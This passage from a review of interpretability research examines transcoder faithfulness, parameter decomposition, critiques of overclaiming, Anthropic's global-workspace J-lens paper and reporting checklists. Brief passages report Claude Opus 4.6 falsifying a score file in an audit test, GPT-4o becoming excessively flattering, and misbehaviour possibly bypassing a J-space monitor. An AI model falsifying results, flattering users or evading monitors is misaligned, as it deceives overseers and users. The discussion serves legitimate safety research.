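Cross-layer transcoders have more ways to match the outputs by another mechanism, because they can predict a layer's output with features from any earlier layer. In the sorting example, the equivalent would be a program that shows the right list after each step but works out every list directly from the first one. Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* that training encourages such shortcuts.

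They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand, so they knew its true mechanism. Its inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are each 1 for true or −1 for false. The answer is 1 if exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

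The first layer computes $e$ through $h$, and the second layer combines them into the answer $i$. If only $a$ and $c$ are true, then $e$ and $g$ are 1 and $i$ is 1. If only $a$ is true, then $e$ is 1, the other three are 0, and $i$ is 0.

Lange and colleagues trained ordinary and cross-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the network's outputs perfectly. The ordinary transcoder for the second layer read the intermediate values $e$ to $h$, as the network does. The cross-layer transcoder had no active features in the second layer, and its eight working features, all in the first layer, acted as a lookup table. Four of them each activated for one of the four inputs with the answer 1 and wrote that answer directly.

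An attribution graph based on this transcoder would omit the second step, even though the original model stops answering when its second-layer neuron is removed. The graph's replacement score would still be perfect, because the transcoder has no reconstruction error for an error node to represent.

Training favors the shortcut because the usual penalty is smaller for one feature that writes to many layers than for many features that each write to one. This penalty depends on the length of all of a feature's output vectors joined end to end. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers therefore counts as $\sqrt{9} = 3$, whereas nine separate features that each write one such vector count as 9 in total. Some transcoders limit only the number of active features, so a feature's extra outputs don't count at all.

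The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs of Gemma 2 2B from cross-layer transcoders, features in the first two layers supplied almost all of the direct contribution to the top output, while in graphs from ordinary transcoders the contribution built up steadily over the layers.

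A cross-layer transcoder that works as intended could produce the same patterns, because it is meant to replace chains of similar features, like the Copenhagen ones, with a few early features. The two kinds of transcoder for Gemma also came from different projects, so their training may explain part of the difference. Lange and colleagues accept that these results are only indirect evidence.

A larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base, showed a milder pattern than GPT-2 small. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on it with 360 active features per token, whose distribution over the 36 layers was learned in training. Layer 3 received 13.8, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, and the last layer received 0.9. They consider the surplus in the early layers consistent with the argument about producing outputs with few active features. But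 layer 16 received the most, 14.4, so the early layers did not dominate as they did in the smaller model.

### The licence example

The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different explanations of the same prediction. The MIT licence, a standard text for sharing software, contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" from the words before it, and Lange and colleagues wanted to know whether it does so purely from memory.

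In the graph from ordinary transcoders, one group of features promotes forms of "sell", and another promotes present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. The model seems to combine general grammar with some memory of the licence. In the cross-layer graph, the computation looks like pure memorisation, because features for "sell" connect mainly to features in the first two layers that respond to particular tokens or are almost always active.

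Lange and colleagues could not find the present-tense features in the cross-layer transcoder, so they tested them on other text. The features activated on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up.

These tests show that the features respond to verb lists in general and can affect the verb form, but not how much the features contribute when the model recites the real licence. Lange and colleagues say that the cross-layer graph may be right here, in which case the model does not have the intermediate step that appears with the ordinary transcoders.

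### Behaviour on unusual inputs

One reader of the Boolean experiment asked for inputs on which the cross-layer transcoder and the original model give different outputs. This reader judges faithfulness by whether the transcoder generalises to unfamiliar inputs, which could be tested with numbers other than 1 and −1.

An invented substitute shows how the test could work. It computes the answer in one step, as the sum of four features of the form

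$$\text{ReLU}(\pm(a - b) \pm (c - d) - 3)$$

with one feature for each combination of signs. This is correct for all 16 ordinary inputs. Now set $a$ and $b$ to 1, $c$ to 1.5 and $d$ to −1.5. In the original, $g$ is 2, so the answer is 1. In the substitute, all four features are 0, and so is the answer.

The reader was told that faithfulness requires more than matching outputs, because two multiplication programs can use different methods and still agree on every input. The reader didn't dispute the definition, but cared about an unfaithful circuit only if it led to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

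The two positions differ less than they seem to, because researchers also want to predict what happens when they intervene. In the Boolean network, suppose $a$ and $c$ are true and a researcher sets $e$ to 0. The original's answer changes from 1 to 0, but the cross-layer transcoder's answer stays at 1 because it never uses $e$. A developer who plans to edit or monitor an intermediate step therefore needs the replacement model to get the steps right, even if its outputs match the original's on every input.

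Before transcoders were common, researchers had found misleading replacement models by testing them on unfamiliar inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to 10 deep. The model had to find the most recent unclosed bracket and match its type. They then simplified how the second attention layer locates that bracket. One method kept only the few dimensions along which the layer's activations vary most.

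The simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns, even with only four dimensions. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The simplified activations seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the original needed.

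Simplifying can also make a model look better than it is. Friedman and colleagues made the layer attend only to its highest-scoring token. The simplified model matched the original well on new patterns, but was slightly more accurate on nesting deeper than in training. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have overestimated the original's accuracy on deeper nesting.

They found a similar problem in models trained on Java code. Simplified versions matched the original less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. There was no clear gap on Java with deeper nesting. The largest differences came when the model had to copy a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head lowered agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in another language.

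*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives one reason for such failures. A network had learned an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping only the two dimensions with the most variation preserved the easy feature perfectly, but performance on the hard one stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four. So how much a feature varies is a poor guide to whether the network needs it.

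These experiments used small models and simplified one part at a time, with methods other than transcoders. They are still relevant to transcoders because a transcoder also learns its approximation from a sample of text.

### Checks and remedies

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares a transcoder with an autoencoder on a testbed in which researchers know the true features. The vectors written by the transcoder's features had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true vectors, against 0.47 for the autoencoder. The paper says that a transcoder cannot use convenient but unfaithful features because it has to reproduce the MLP's behaviour. Olah's datapoint feature is a counterexample to that claim, and a similarity of 0.71 is well below a perfect match of 1. The result still gives some support for using transcoders over autoencoders when the aim is to recover an MLP's features.

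Lange and colleagues think the most promising change to cross-layer transcoders is to penalize a feature separately for each layer it writes to. The penalty for writing to nine layers would then be 9 instead of 3. They had not tried this, but another reader reported a small trial on Qwen 3. The change made little difference to how active features were distributed over the layers and made training harder to tune. The trial did not test whether the resulting circuits were more faithful.

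Another proposal is to discourage large differences between layers in the number of active features. The experiments by Zhuo and colleagues suggest this would make the transcoder only slightly worse. A transcoder with exactly 10 active features in every layer left 27.6% of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 27.1% for one whose distribution across layers was learned in training. Their replacement scores were 0.58 and 0.62, respectively. But early features could still write to every later layer, so equal numbers don't rule out shortcuts. The Boolean example shows that the second transcoder's higher replacement score isn't evidence against shortcuts either.

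Lange and colleagues also suggest letting features write only to the next few layers. This would prevent the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training, but features could still skip steps within that range.

Shabalin and Piotrowski started each transcoder feature close to one of the MLP's neurons instead of at random. After training, 92% of features still had input weights resembling a neuron's, compared with 11% from a random start. The transcoders also trained faster and had fewer unused features. Some resemblance is expected because the features started near neurons, but the result shows that a transcoder can reconstruct the MLP's output well while its features stay close to the neurons. A feature that resembles a neuron can still activate on different inputs.

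### Splitting up the original weights

Parameter decomposition avoids a substitute with a different architecture. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each of a network's weight matrices into a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each piece reads from one direction, $V_c$, and writes to one direction, $U_c$. The pieces and the remainder $\Delta$, which training keeps small, add up exactly to the original network's weights, so researchers can remove a piece by subtracting it from the weights.

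An exact sum doesn't guarantee that the pieces are meaningful. Suppose a network has a single weight of 2, so it doubles its input, and the data contains only the inputs 1 and 3. A decomposition could invent a piece with weight 2 for the input 1, another with weight 2 for the input 3, and a third with weight −2 to make the total correct. For the input 1, the outputs are:

| Pieces switched on | Total weight | Output |
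|---|---|---|
| Only the piece for input 1 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |
| The pieces for inputs 1 and 3 | 4 | 4 |
| The piece for input 1 and the one with weight −2 | 0 | 0 |

This decomposition is a lookup table, much like Olah's datapoint feature. It passes if researchers test only the relevant piece. It also passes if they test all the pieces together, because the irrelevant ones cancel. It fails when they switch on only some of the irrelevant pieces.

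Bushnaq and colleagues therefore define mechanistic faithfulness as requiring that the pieces that matter for an input produce the original output regardless of which other pieces are on. During training, a small network estimates how much each piece matters for each token. The method then switches the unimportant pieces partly or fully off, either at random or in the combination that a search finds most damaging, and penalises any change in the output.

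They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and ended up with about 10,000 pieces in use, of which about 205 mattered for an average token. Keeping only those pieces raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original had reached after about 12% of its training. So the selected pieces reproduce much of what the model does, but not all of it.

The worst-case test was harder to pass. KL divergence measures how far the output probabilities move from the original model's, and it is 0 if they stay the same. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination and 25.3 after 160 steps, so the supposedly unimportant pieces could destroy the model's predictions. The decomposition is therefore only partly faithful by its own definition.

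As with adversarial tests of circuits, complete robustness might be the wrong goal, since a thorough search can exploit noise. Bushnaq and colleagues haven't settled how much robustness is enough, but they suggest requiring it for the ablations that researchers would realistically perform. This is workable, though a paper would have to state which ablations it means, because its claim would be relative to them.

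The decomposition needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same loss, but this advantage disappeared when both had the same training objective. Its clearer benefit is that researchers can test an explanation directly on the original model. For a prompt with an open "<", the model gave ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing two parts identified in the attribution graph lowered this to 0.046 and made other closing symbols more likely.

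Bushnaq and colleagues also changed what one piece writes, so that the model would complete emoticons with "o" to make a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. The researchers say they chose a favourable case.

The attribution graphs are also incomplete explanations. They show how strongly one piece influences another on a given input, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graphs alone. Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study how the pieces combine inside the MLP neurons.

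## Criticism of overclaiming, and the replies

Bushnaq and colleagues are open about the limits of their decomposition, but critics of mechanistic interpretability think that too many other papers claim more than their experiments tested. Some critics object to the wording and others to the results, and a good reply to one objection may not answer the other.

### Intuition and selected examples

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, argued that machine-learning papers often present speculation as explanation. One of their examples is batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training. Its inventors said it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", meaning changes in the distribution of a network's activations as training proceeds. They never said how to measure those changes, so nobody could check the explanation,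 and later work suggested it may be wrong. Other researchers still repeated it as a well-known fact.

Lipton and Steinhardt also criticize their own papers. They accept speculation as long as authors label it. For example, the inventors of dropout, another training technique, compared it to sexual reproduction in a section headed "Motivation", where readers were unlikely to mistake the comparison for a result. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or get a system to work. The IOI explanation does fairly well on this test, because Wang and colleagues used it to predict that repeating "Mary" would cause errors.

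Readers of Lipton and Steinhardt's drafts objected that a field might make more progress by publishing quickly and untidily than by publishing carefully. For instance, a breakthrough paper on image classification combined several techniques, some of which later proved unnecessary, without testing each one. Delaying the paper for those tests might have done the field more harm than good. Lipton and Steinhardt accept this but think most papers could meet their standards with a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing.

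In 2023, an AI safety researcher made a similar complaint about mechanistic work in particular, including feature visualisation, which generates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. The cover images of a 2017 article by Olah and colleagues are easy to describe, but the researcher found typical generated images from a deep layer of another image classifier much less clear. The researcher also cited an experiment in which people predicted a neuron's responses better from ordinary images than from generated ones.

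How researchers select examples matters even if every published example is correct. If a team looks at 50 neurons and presents three with clear patterns, readers learn nothing about the other 47. The critic saw the same problem with tasks, since the papers didn't explain how the tasks were chosen. A team could try ten tasks and publish the one whose mechanism it could understand. The tasks were also simple enough for a person to guess the mechanism in advance, which isn't possible for most of what large models do.

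One reader replied that the 2017 article shows why generated images are useful. Ordinary images that activate a neuron can have several things in common, and a generated image can show which of them the neuron responds to. The critic agreed that the two methods complement each other but still wanted tests with measurable outcomes.

Olah and Nanda discussed the critique with its author before publication, and Nanda corrected a misreading of one paper. In the published version, the critic credits Wang and colleagues with good ablation tests and says that Nanda's 2023 study left little room for doubt about how its network worked. The disagreement was therefore mostly about how far such results would carry over to harder cases. In 2025 the critic and Nanda joined other mechanistic researchers in writing the review by Sharkey and colleagues, which warns that researchers have commonly confused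 hypotheses with conclusions.

### The word "mechanistic"

Calling a study "mechanistic" can suggest that it identifies a mechanism. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four meanings of the word in use. The table applies each meaning to a hypothetical study in which university linguists train a probe to read grammatical number from a model's activations but never intervene on the model.

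| Meaning | What it covers | The linguists' probe |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | No |
| Broad technical | Any description of a network's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Work by the community that calls itself mechanistic | No |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research, especially on language models | Yes |

Only the narrow technical meaning of "mechanistic" concerns the strength of the evidence. The cultural meanings describe who did the work or which field it belongs to. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of a popular 2022 guide in which Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic but did not count the paper he credited with the technique.

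Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. The distinction made sense in computer vision, where saliency maps were the dominant method but were increasingly doubted. But language researchers had been studying neurons, attention heads and layers for years, and the mechanistic community often overlooked their work when it moved to language models. One of those researchers, Yonatan Belinkov, complained publicly in 2023 that a new paper ignored about five years of research on its topic.

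This also harmed the science, because the newcomers ran into problems that others had already found. By 2019, researchers had shown that badly designed probes could seem to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. In 2025, Heap and colleagues reported a similar failure in the automated scores of autoencoder features. Researchers already knew the remedy, which was to compare results with a random model.

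Saphra and Wiegreffe say that the newer work went beyond earlier descriptions of single attention heads by explaining how pairs of heads interact, and that its claims about attention more often have causal support. They also credit the mechanistic community with making the subject popular. Saphra has since co-written *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which treats much of the earlier research as part of the field's history. Including that research answers the complaint about credit well, but it makes the label even broader and therefore less informative about evidence.

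### The attention dispute of 2019

Researchers in natural language processing had already argued over whether a visible part of a network explains its output. Many text classifiers of the time used an attention layer, which assigned the words weights that added up to 1. Researchers often displayed these weights as a heat map and treated the highlighted words as the reasons for a prediction.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They first compared the weights with other measures of importance, such as how much the prediction changed when they removed a word, and found that the measures often disagreed. They then kept the rest of the network fixed and looked for very different attention weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. They often found such weights, and concluded that a heat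 map of the original weights could not be taken as the reason for the prediction.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier reads "a brilliant film", and an earlier layer has already mixed information between the words, so that each position carries a score of 2 for a positive review. The classifier's output is the weighted average of the three scores:

$$0.1 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 2 = 2, \qquad 0.8 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 2 = 2$$

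The first set of weights highlights "brilliant" and the second highlights "a", but the output is the same.

Sarah Wiegreffe, who later co-wrote *Mechanistic?*, replied with Yuval Pinter in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They made four tests:

- They gave every word the same weight. On some datasets the classifier did about as well as before, so those datasets could not show whether learned attention was informative.
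- They retrained the classifier from different random starting values, to see how much the weights normally vary.
- They trained whole new models to make similar predictions with different attention weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights one prediction at a time, in a network trained to work with the original ones.
- They inserted weights from trained models into a simpler classifier that processed each word separately. The original weights were more useful there than the ones trained to be different, so they had captured something about the words.

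Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one. If other attention weights give the same output, that counts against calling the original weights *the* explanation, but they could still be *an* explanation. The same distinction applies to calling something "the circuit" or "a circuit".

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, a core part of the dispute was whether an explanation has to be faithful by definition. Later work, including Jacovi and Goldberg's, separated faithfulness from plausibility so that authors could say which they meant. Saphra and Wiegreffe see a similar disagreement over vocabulary in the debate about whether Makelov and colleagues had found an "illusion". In both cases, the experiments were informative whichever side was right about the terminology.

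### Whether the programme can deliver

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think the field would fail even if its papers worded their claims better. They compare large models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. They think complex systems have too many weak interactions for anyone to explain their behaviour from the smallest parts up.

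Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave things out, and they expect it to leave out the unusual cases that matter most for safety. An advanced model's weights can take up terabytes, while such an explanation might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph captured what the model does, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model.

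This is a strong argument against a short explanation of a whole model, but most circuit papers try to explain a single behaviour. A few sentences could describe how GPT-2 small chooses a name in one kind of sentence without summarising the rest of the network. But the point about unusual cases applies even to single behaviours, as Friedman and colleagues showed with their simplified bracket-matching models.

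Hendrycks and Hiscott back up their argument with a list of disappointments:

- Feature visualisations are often hard to interpret unless someone has selected them.
- Some saliency maps hardly change when researchers randomise layers of the network.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished on another dataset.
- A months-long study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, found components involved in one task, but they did less well when the format changed slightly.
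- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

They conclude from this record that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". The record does not support so strong a conclusion. It includes saliency maps, which Olah wanted to distinguish from mechanistic work, and the Chinchilla study, which produced a partial explanation. They also open by saying that Google DeepMind had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability, although their later account of the decision is about sparse autoencoders.

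Some critics of mechanistic interpretability propose representation engineering instead, which looks for patterns across many neurons and then amplifies or suppresses them. They say researchers have used it to make models more honest and to edit the models' values. These claims need the same scrutiny as claims about circuits, since steering a model towards honest answers doesn't show how it represents honesty.

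In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the interpretability researcher Christopher Potts responds to several of the same arguments, though he doesn't mention Hendrycks and Hiscott. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. He accepts that current methods may fail and takes this as a reason to look for better ones. His comparison with biology shows that interpretability isn't hopeless in principle, but it doesn't answer the compression argument, because every accurate explanation of a system could be too long to use even for someone with full access to it.

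Potts says that interpretability has already improved AI systems. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for inspecting image classifiers to design a better classifier. The discovery of induction heads later helped researchers improve state-space models, an alternative to transformers. But Potts also counts informal analysis of how networks learn and behave as interpretability. Examples of useful interpretability are easy to find under such a broad definition, but it is much harder to tell from them whether reverse-engineering circuits is useful.

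He agrees with the sceptics about interpretability's record on safety so far. Interpretability "has not really come close to achieving this goal yet", he writes, and most gains have come from testing behaviour, adjusting training and designing software well. His example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became excessively flattering. People noticed the problem in its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, they did not use circuit analysis.

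If his own livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and invest seriously in interpretability for the long term. Hendrycks and Hiscott would reduce investment in interpretability. They and Potts agree more about what the field has achieved for safety than about what it might achieve, and past results cannot settle their disagreement about its potential.

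### Judging the work by measurable tasks

Nanda and colleagues responded to the field's disappointments in 2025 by proposing "pragmatic interpretability". As Joshi and colleagues summarise it, researchers should start with an ultimate goal, choose a measurable proxy task that would bring them closer to it, and judge their methods by results on that task. A team that wants to catch harmful requests would measure how many its detector catches, and give little weight to whether its features have readable labels or reconstruct activations well.

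Reporting only how well a tool performs on a test removes one source of overclaiming. For example, "Our detector caught 95% of the harmful requests in this test" is not a claim about how the model represents harm.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy is useful only if it carries over to the real goal. Suppose that every harmful request in a test set is hostile in tone and every harmless one is polite. A detector that responds only to tone would get a perfect score:

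| Request | In the test set? | Harmful? | Flagged by the tone detector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile and harmful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Polite and harmless | Yes | No | No |
| Polite and harmful | No | Yes | No |
| Hostile and harmless | No | No | Yes |

The score cannot distinguish this detector from one that responds to harm, so the two belong to the same equivalence class until someone tests the last two kinds of request. Joshi and colleagues therefore argue that identifiability requires a proxy to rule out internal explanations that would pass the test but fail at the real goal.

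They cite evidence that such failures happen. Probes built on autoencoder features have failed when the type of input changed, and edits to a model's facts have reverted when someone paraphrased the question. They regard the probe failures as a reason to constrain and evaluate autoencoders better rather than abandon them.

A pragmatist could accept all of this and add polite harmful requests to the test set. That would expose the tone detector without anyone identifying what the model represents. Identifiability results also depend on assumptions, such as tone and harm varying separately in the training data, and Joshi and colleagues accept that those assumptions might not hold in deployment. Their objection matters most when nobody can list the missing cases in advance, as with new jailbreaks. Researchers then need some further reason to expect a high score on a proxy to hold.

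### Titles and public summaries

Even careful papers can have titles that leave out the work's limitations. For example, the title *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* doesn't indicate that the paper's method often failed to give its authors satisfying insight. Titles have little room for such details, but the 186-claim study found strong wording in the body of papers too.

Lipton and Steinhardt call a related problem suggestive definitions. An author gives a technical idea a name with an everyday meaning, and readers apply that meaning to the idea. One of their examples is the "consciousness prior", a proposal for designing neural networks. Another is a claim of "dermatologist-level" skin cancer classification, which hides that a dermatologist deals with a much wider range of situations than a program tested on images like those it was trained on. Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that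 press coverage and investors reward such language, but they aren't sure whether it attracts the money or results from it.

### The global-workspace paper

In July 2026, Anthropic published Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, whose title makes a large claim. According to global workspace theory, many specialised systems in the brain work in parallel without our awareness, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared workspace that many of them can read.

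Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar using a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream affects the final layer, averaged over positions and a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Together, $J_\ell$ and the matrix that produces the model's output scores give a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the "spider" direction makes the model, on average, more likely to write "spider" now or later. The J-space is the set of activations that can be formed by combining a few of these directions.

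*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's public summary of the paper, describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" before Claude answered. When the researchers replaced the "Soccer" pattern with the "Rugby" one, Claude said rugby. Anthropic concludes that the answer "is genuinely read out of the J-space". But the researchers had defined the "Rugby" pattern as one that makes the model more likely to write "Rugby", so the result is close to what one would expect from the definition.

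A better test uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which Claude completes with "8". When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with "ant", it answered "6". The "ant" direction was defined by its effect on the word "ant", so the definition doesn't explain why the number changed. In another experiment, a single swap from "France" to "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. This is good evidence that several computations can use the same representation.

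The researchers also removed the most active J-space contents throughout the text. Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Its summaries and rhyming poems became worse than those of a much smaller model. Because some abilities survived, general damage to the network probably doesn't explain the losses.

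These are interventions on the original network, so they avoid the main problem with attribution graphs. They support the claim that Claude uses J-space representations for some kinds of reasoning. Whether those representations "form a global workspace" depends on how many of the theory's features a workspace must have. Gurnee and colleagues "do not claim" to have found the full architecture that the theory ascribes to the brain. They note that a transformer has no obviously separate input processors, and that the broadcast happens in a single pass through the layers instead of in recurrent loops. They often use the more cautious term "workspace-like" in the text, but not in the title.

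The title also refers to "language models" in general, but Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large production models and don't know whether smaller ones have an equally rich workspace, a weaker one or none.

Anthropic's public summary keeps several of the paper's limits. It explains the differences from the brain, says that the lens can name only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and says that the experiments don't show that Claude can have experiences. Elsewhere it is more confident than the paper:

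| Subject | Gurnee and colleagues | Anthropic's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the lens | At some points, the top words "are ones we cannot make sense of" | The lens gives a list of words "which we can simply read" |
| Deliberate and automatic processing | For an arbitrary computation, "we have no way of predicting in advance" whether it will use the J-space | "we can make a meaningful distinction" between Claude's deliberate and automatic decisions |
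| Safety monitoring | They are not comfortable claiming that it is "sufficient for alignment monitoring" | "we are optimistic about its ability to catch safety issues" |

None of these pairs is a flat contradiction. Researchers can use a swap to find out afterwards whether a computation used the J-space, even if they couldn't have predicted it, and a tool can catch some problems without catching all of them. But the summary doesn't mention that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space, as fluent writing does. A company would need to know this specific reason for caution when deciding whether to rely on the lens for monitoring.

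The summary also uses mental language for what the lens shows. In a pre-release audit test, Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a score file, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. Anthropic writes that the lens "reveals its intentions". The measurement shows that the activation would tend, on average, to make the model say "manipulation". That could reflect a plan to deceive, or the model could be recognising what it is doing. The result holds under either reading, and both would be useful to an auditor.

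A claim in the paper's introduction is also stronger than one of its results supports. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model on what it would say if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect on its principles, and its behaviour improved even without interruptions. They say in the introduction that removing the resulting concepts from the J-space "largely reverts" the improvement. On a deception benchmark, however, removing them raised the trained model's score only from 0.05 to 0.23, which they describe as "reversing part of the gain".

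Anthropic chose outside experts, invited them to respond, and published their views as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, are two of the neuroscientists who developed the neuronal version of global workspace theory. They exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in May and June, while Anthropic's paper was still changing, partly in response to these exchanges. They marked the passages of their commentary that discuss findings made after their first draft, so readers can see which results came after the outside questions began.

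Nanda's commentary includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. This tests the results more directly than any argument about the word "workspace", and it gives some support to the title's reference to language models in general. *J-Space*, an outside explainer, also reproduces a small example on an open model. It concludes, as Anthropic does, that the paper does not show whether Claude has subjective experience.

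## Reporting rules, and two claims revised

Readers had to compare Anthropic's paper with its public summary to find out how far the evidence for its global-workspace claim went. Three proposals from 2026 would make the limits of a paper's evidence easier to find. Joshi and colleagues want authors to complete a short checklist, Lin and Liu want them to list the assumptions behind their causal claims, and Lan and colleagues want researchers to keep reviewing claims after publication. None of the groups reports that a conference or journal has adopted its rules, and Lan and colleagues had not yet gathered users for the reviewing platform they describe.

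### A seven-item checklist

The table below fills in the checklist for an invented probing study whose conclusion is "layer 8 encodes whether the subject is plural". Several answers come from Joshi and colleagues' examples.

| Item | Answer |
|---|---|
| What I am measuring | Accuracy of a probe for "plural" on the residual stream at layer 8 |
| Rung of my method | Association |
| Rung my claim requires | Counterfactual |
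| Does the method reach that rung? | No, so add an intervention or write "is decodable from" |
| Alternatives I have not ruled out | The probe may respond to the length of the word |
| What I varied to test robustness | Prompt templates and random seeds |
| Where the claim applies | GPT-2 small, English subject–verb agreement |

The checklist would catch a causal claim that rests only on a probe, a claim to have found "the circuit" by an author who tested no alternatives, and a general claim based on one set of prompts. Joshi and colleagues wrote it for authors, but reviewers could also use it by comparing the authors' answers with the paper.

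The answer "counterfactual" in the table follows the codebook. The invented study would pass under the checklist's looser use of "encodes". Joshi and colleagues also classify methods inconsistently. The codebook lists swaps of aligned subspaces as interventional evidence, while the checklist gives interchange interventions as an example of counterfactual evidence. A reader would probably learn more from the items on alternatives and scope, which don't depend on the ladder.

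### Assumptions behind a good score

Lin and Liu ask for more than a checklist. They mainly argue that validation is different from identification. A validation metric measures what changed when researchers intervened, but that change can single out one mechanism only if certain conditions, called identification assumptions, hold. For example, a patch may restore a model's preference for "Mary". To conclude that the model normally finds the name through the patched heads, researchers also have to assume that the patch didn't activate a normally inactive route.

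Their paper pairs four common methods with the assumptions that the usual scores leave untested:

| Method | What authors usually report | What they also assume | Why the score doesn't test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Effect of the patch on the output | The patch works through the normal route, and the circuit includes every relevant route | The effect can travel through dormant or parallel routes |
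| Steering with autoencoder features | Change in behaviour | The features are the model's own units and don't split into simpler ones | A feature can affect behaviour without being one of those units |
| Causal abstraction | How often swaps have the predicted effect | The search found a genuine match between network and algorithm | The search can learn a spurious match |
| Probing with ablation | Effect of the ablation | The information sits in the ablated part, and ablation removes all of it | If nothing changes, the information may be spread over other parts |

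Earlier experiments show that two of these assumptions can fail. Makelov and colleagues built a three-unit network in which a patch worked through a dormant unit, and Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm perfectly to untrained models.

Lin and Liu take their remedy from econometrics. An economist who claims that a training course raised wages has to explain why the people who took it are comparable with those who didn't. The explanation may be wrong, but critics know what to attack. Lin and Liu would require authors to:

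1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or a claim about association.
2. Name the identification strategy if the claim is causal, meaning the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the cause.
3. Include a numbered section of assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. Give, for each core assumption, a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it.
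5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if a core assumption failed.

Lin and Liu recommend that the conferences NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML add these requirements to their submission checklists. The fourth requirement is weaker than it looks, because an author can meet it by naming a finding that would count against the assumption, without looking for one. Elsewhere Lin and Liu ask authors to test or stress at least one core assumption, which would be a better rule.

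The comparison with econometrics is also limited. Economists often can't run the experiment they want, so they need assumptions even to estimate an effect. An interpretability researcher can ablate a head, rerun the same prompts and measure the effect directly, so the claim "ablating this head lowers accuracy on these prompts" needs very little defence. The assumptions matter when the author goes on to describe the model's normal mechanism.

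### What the audits show

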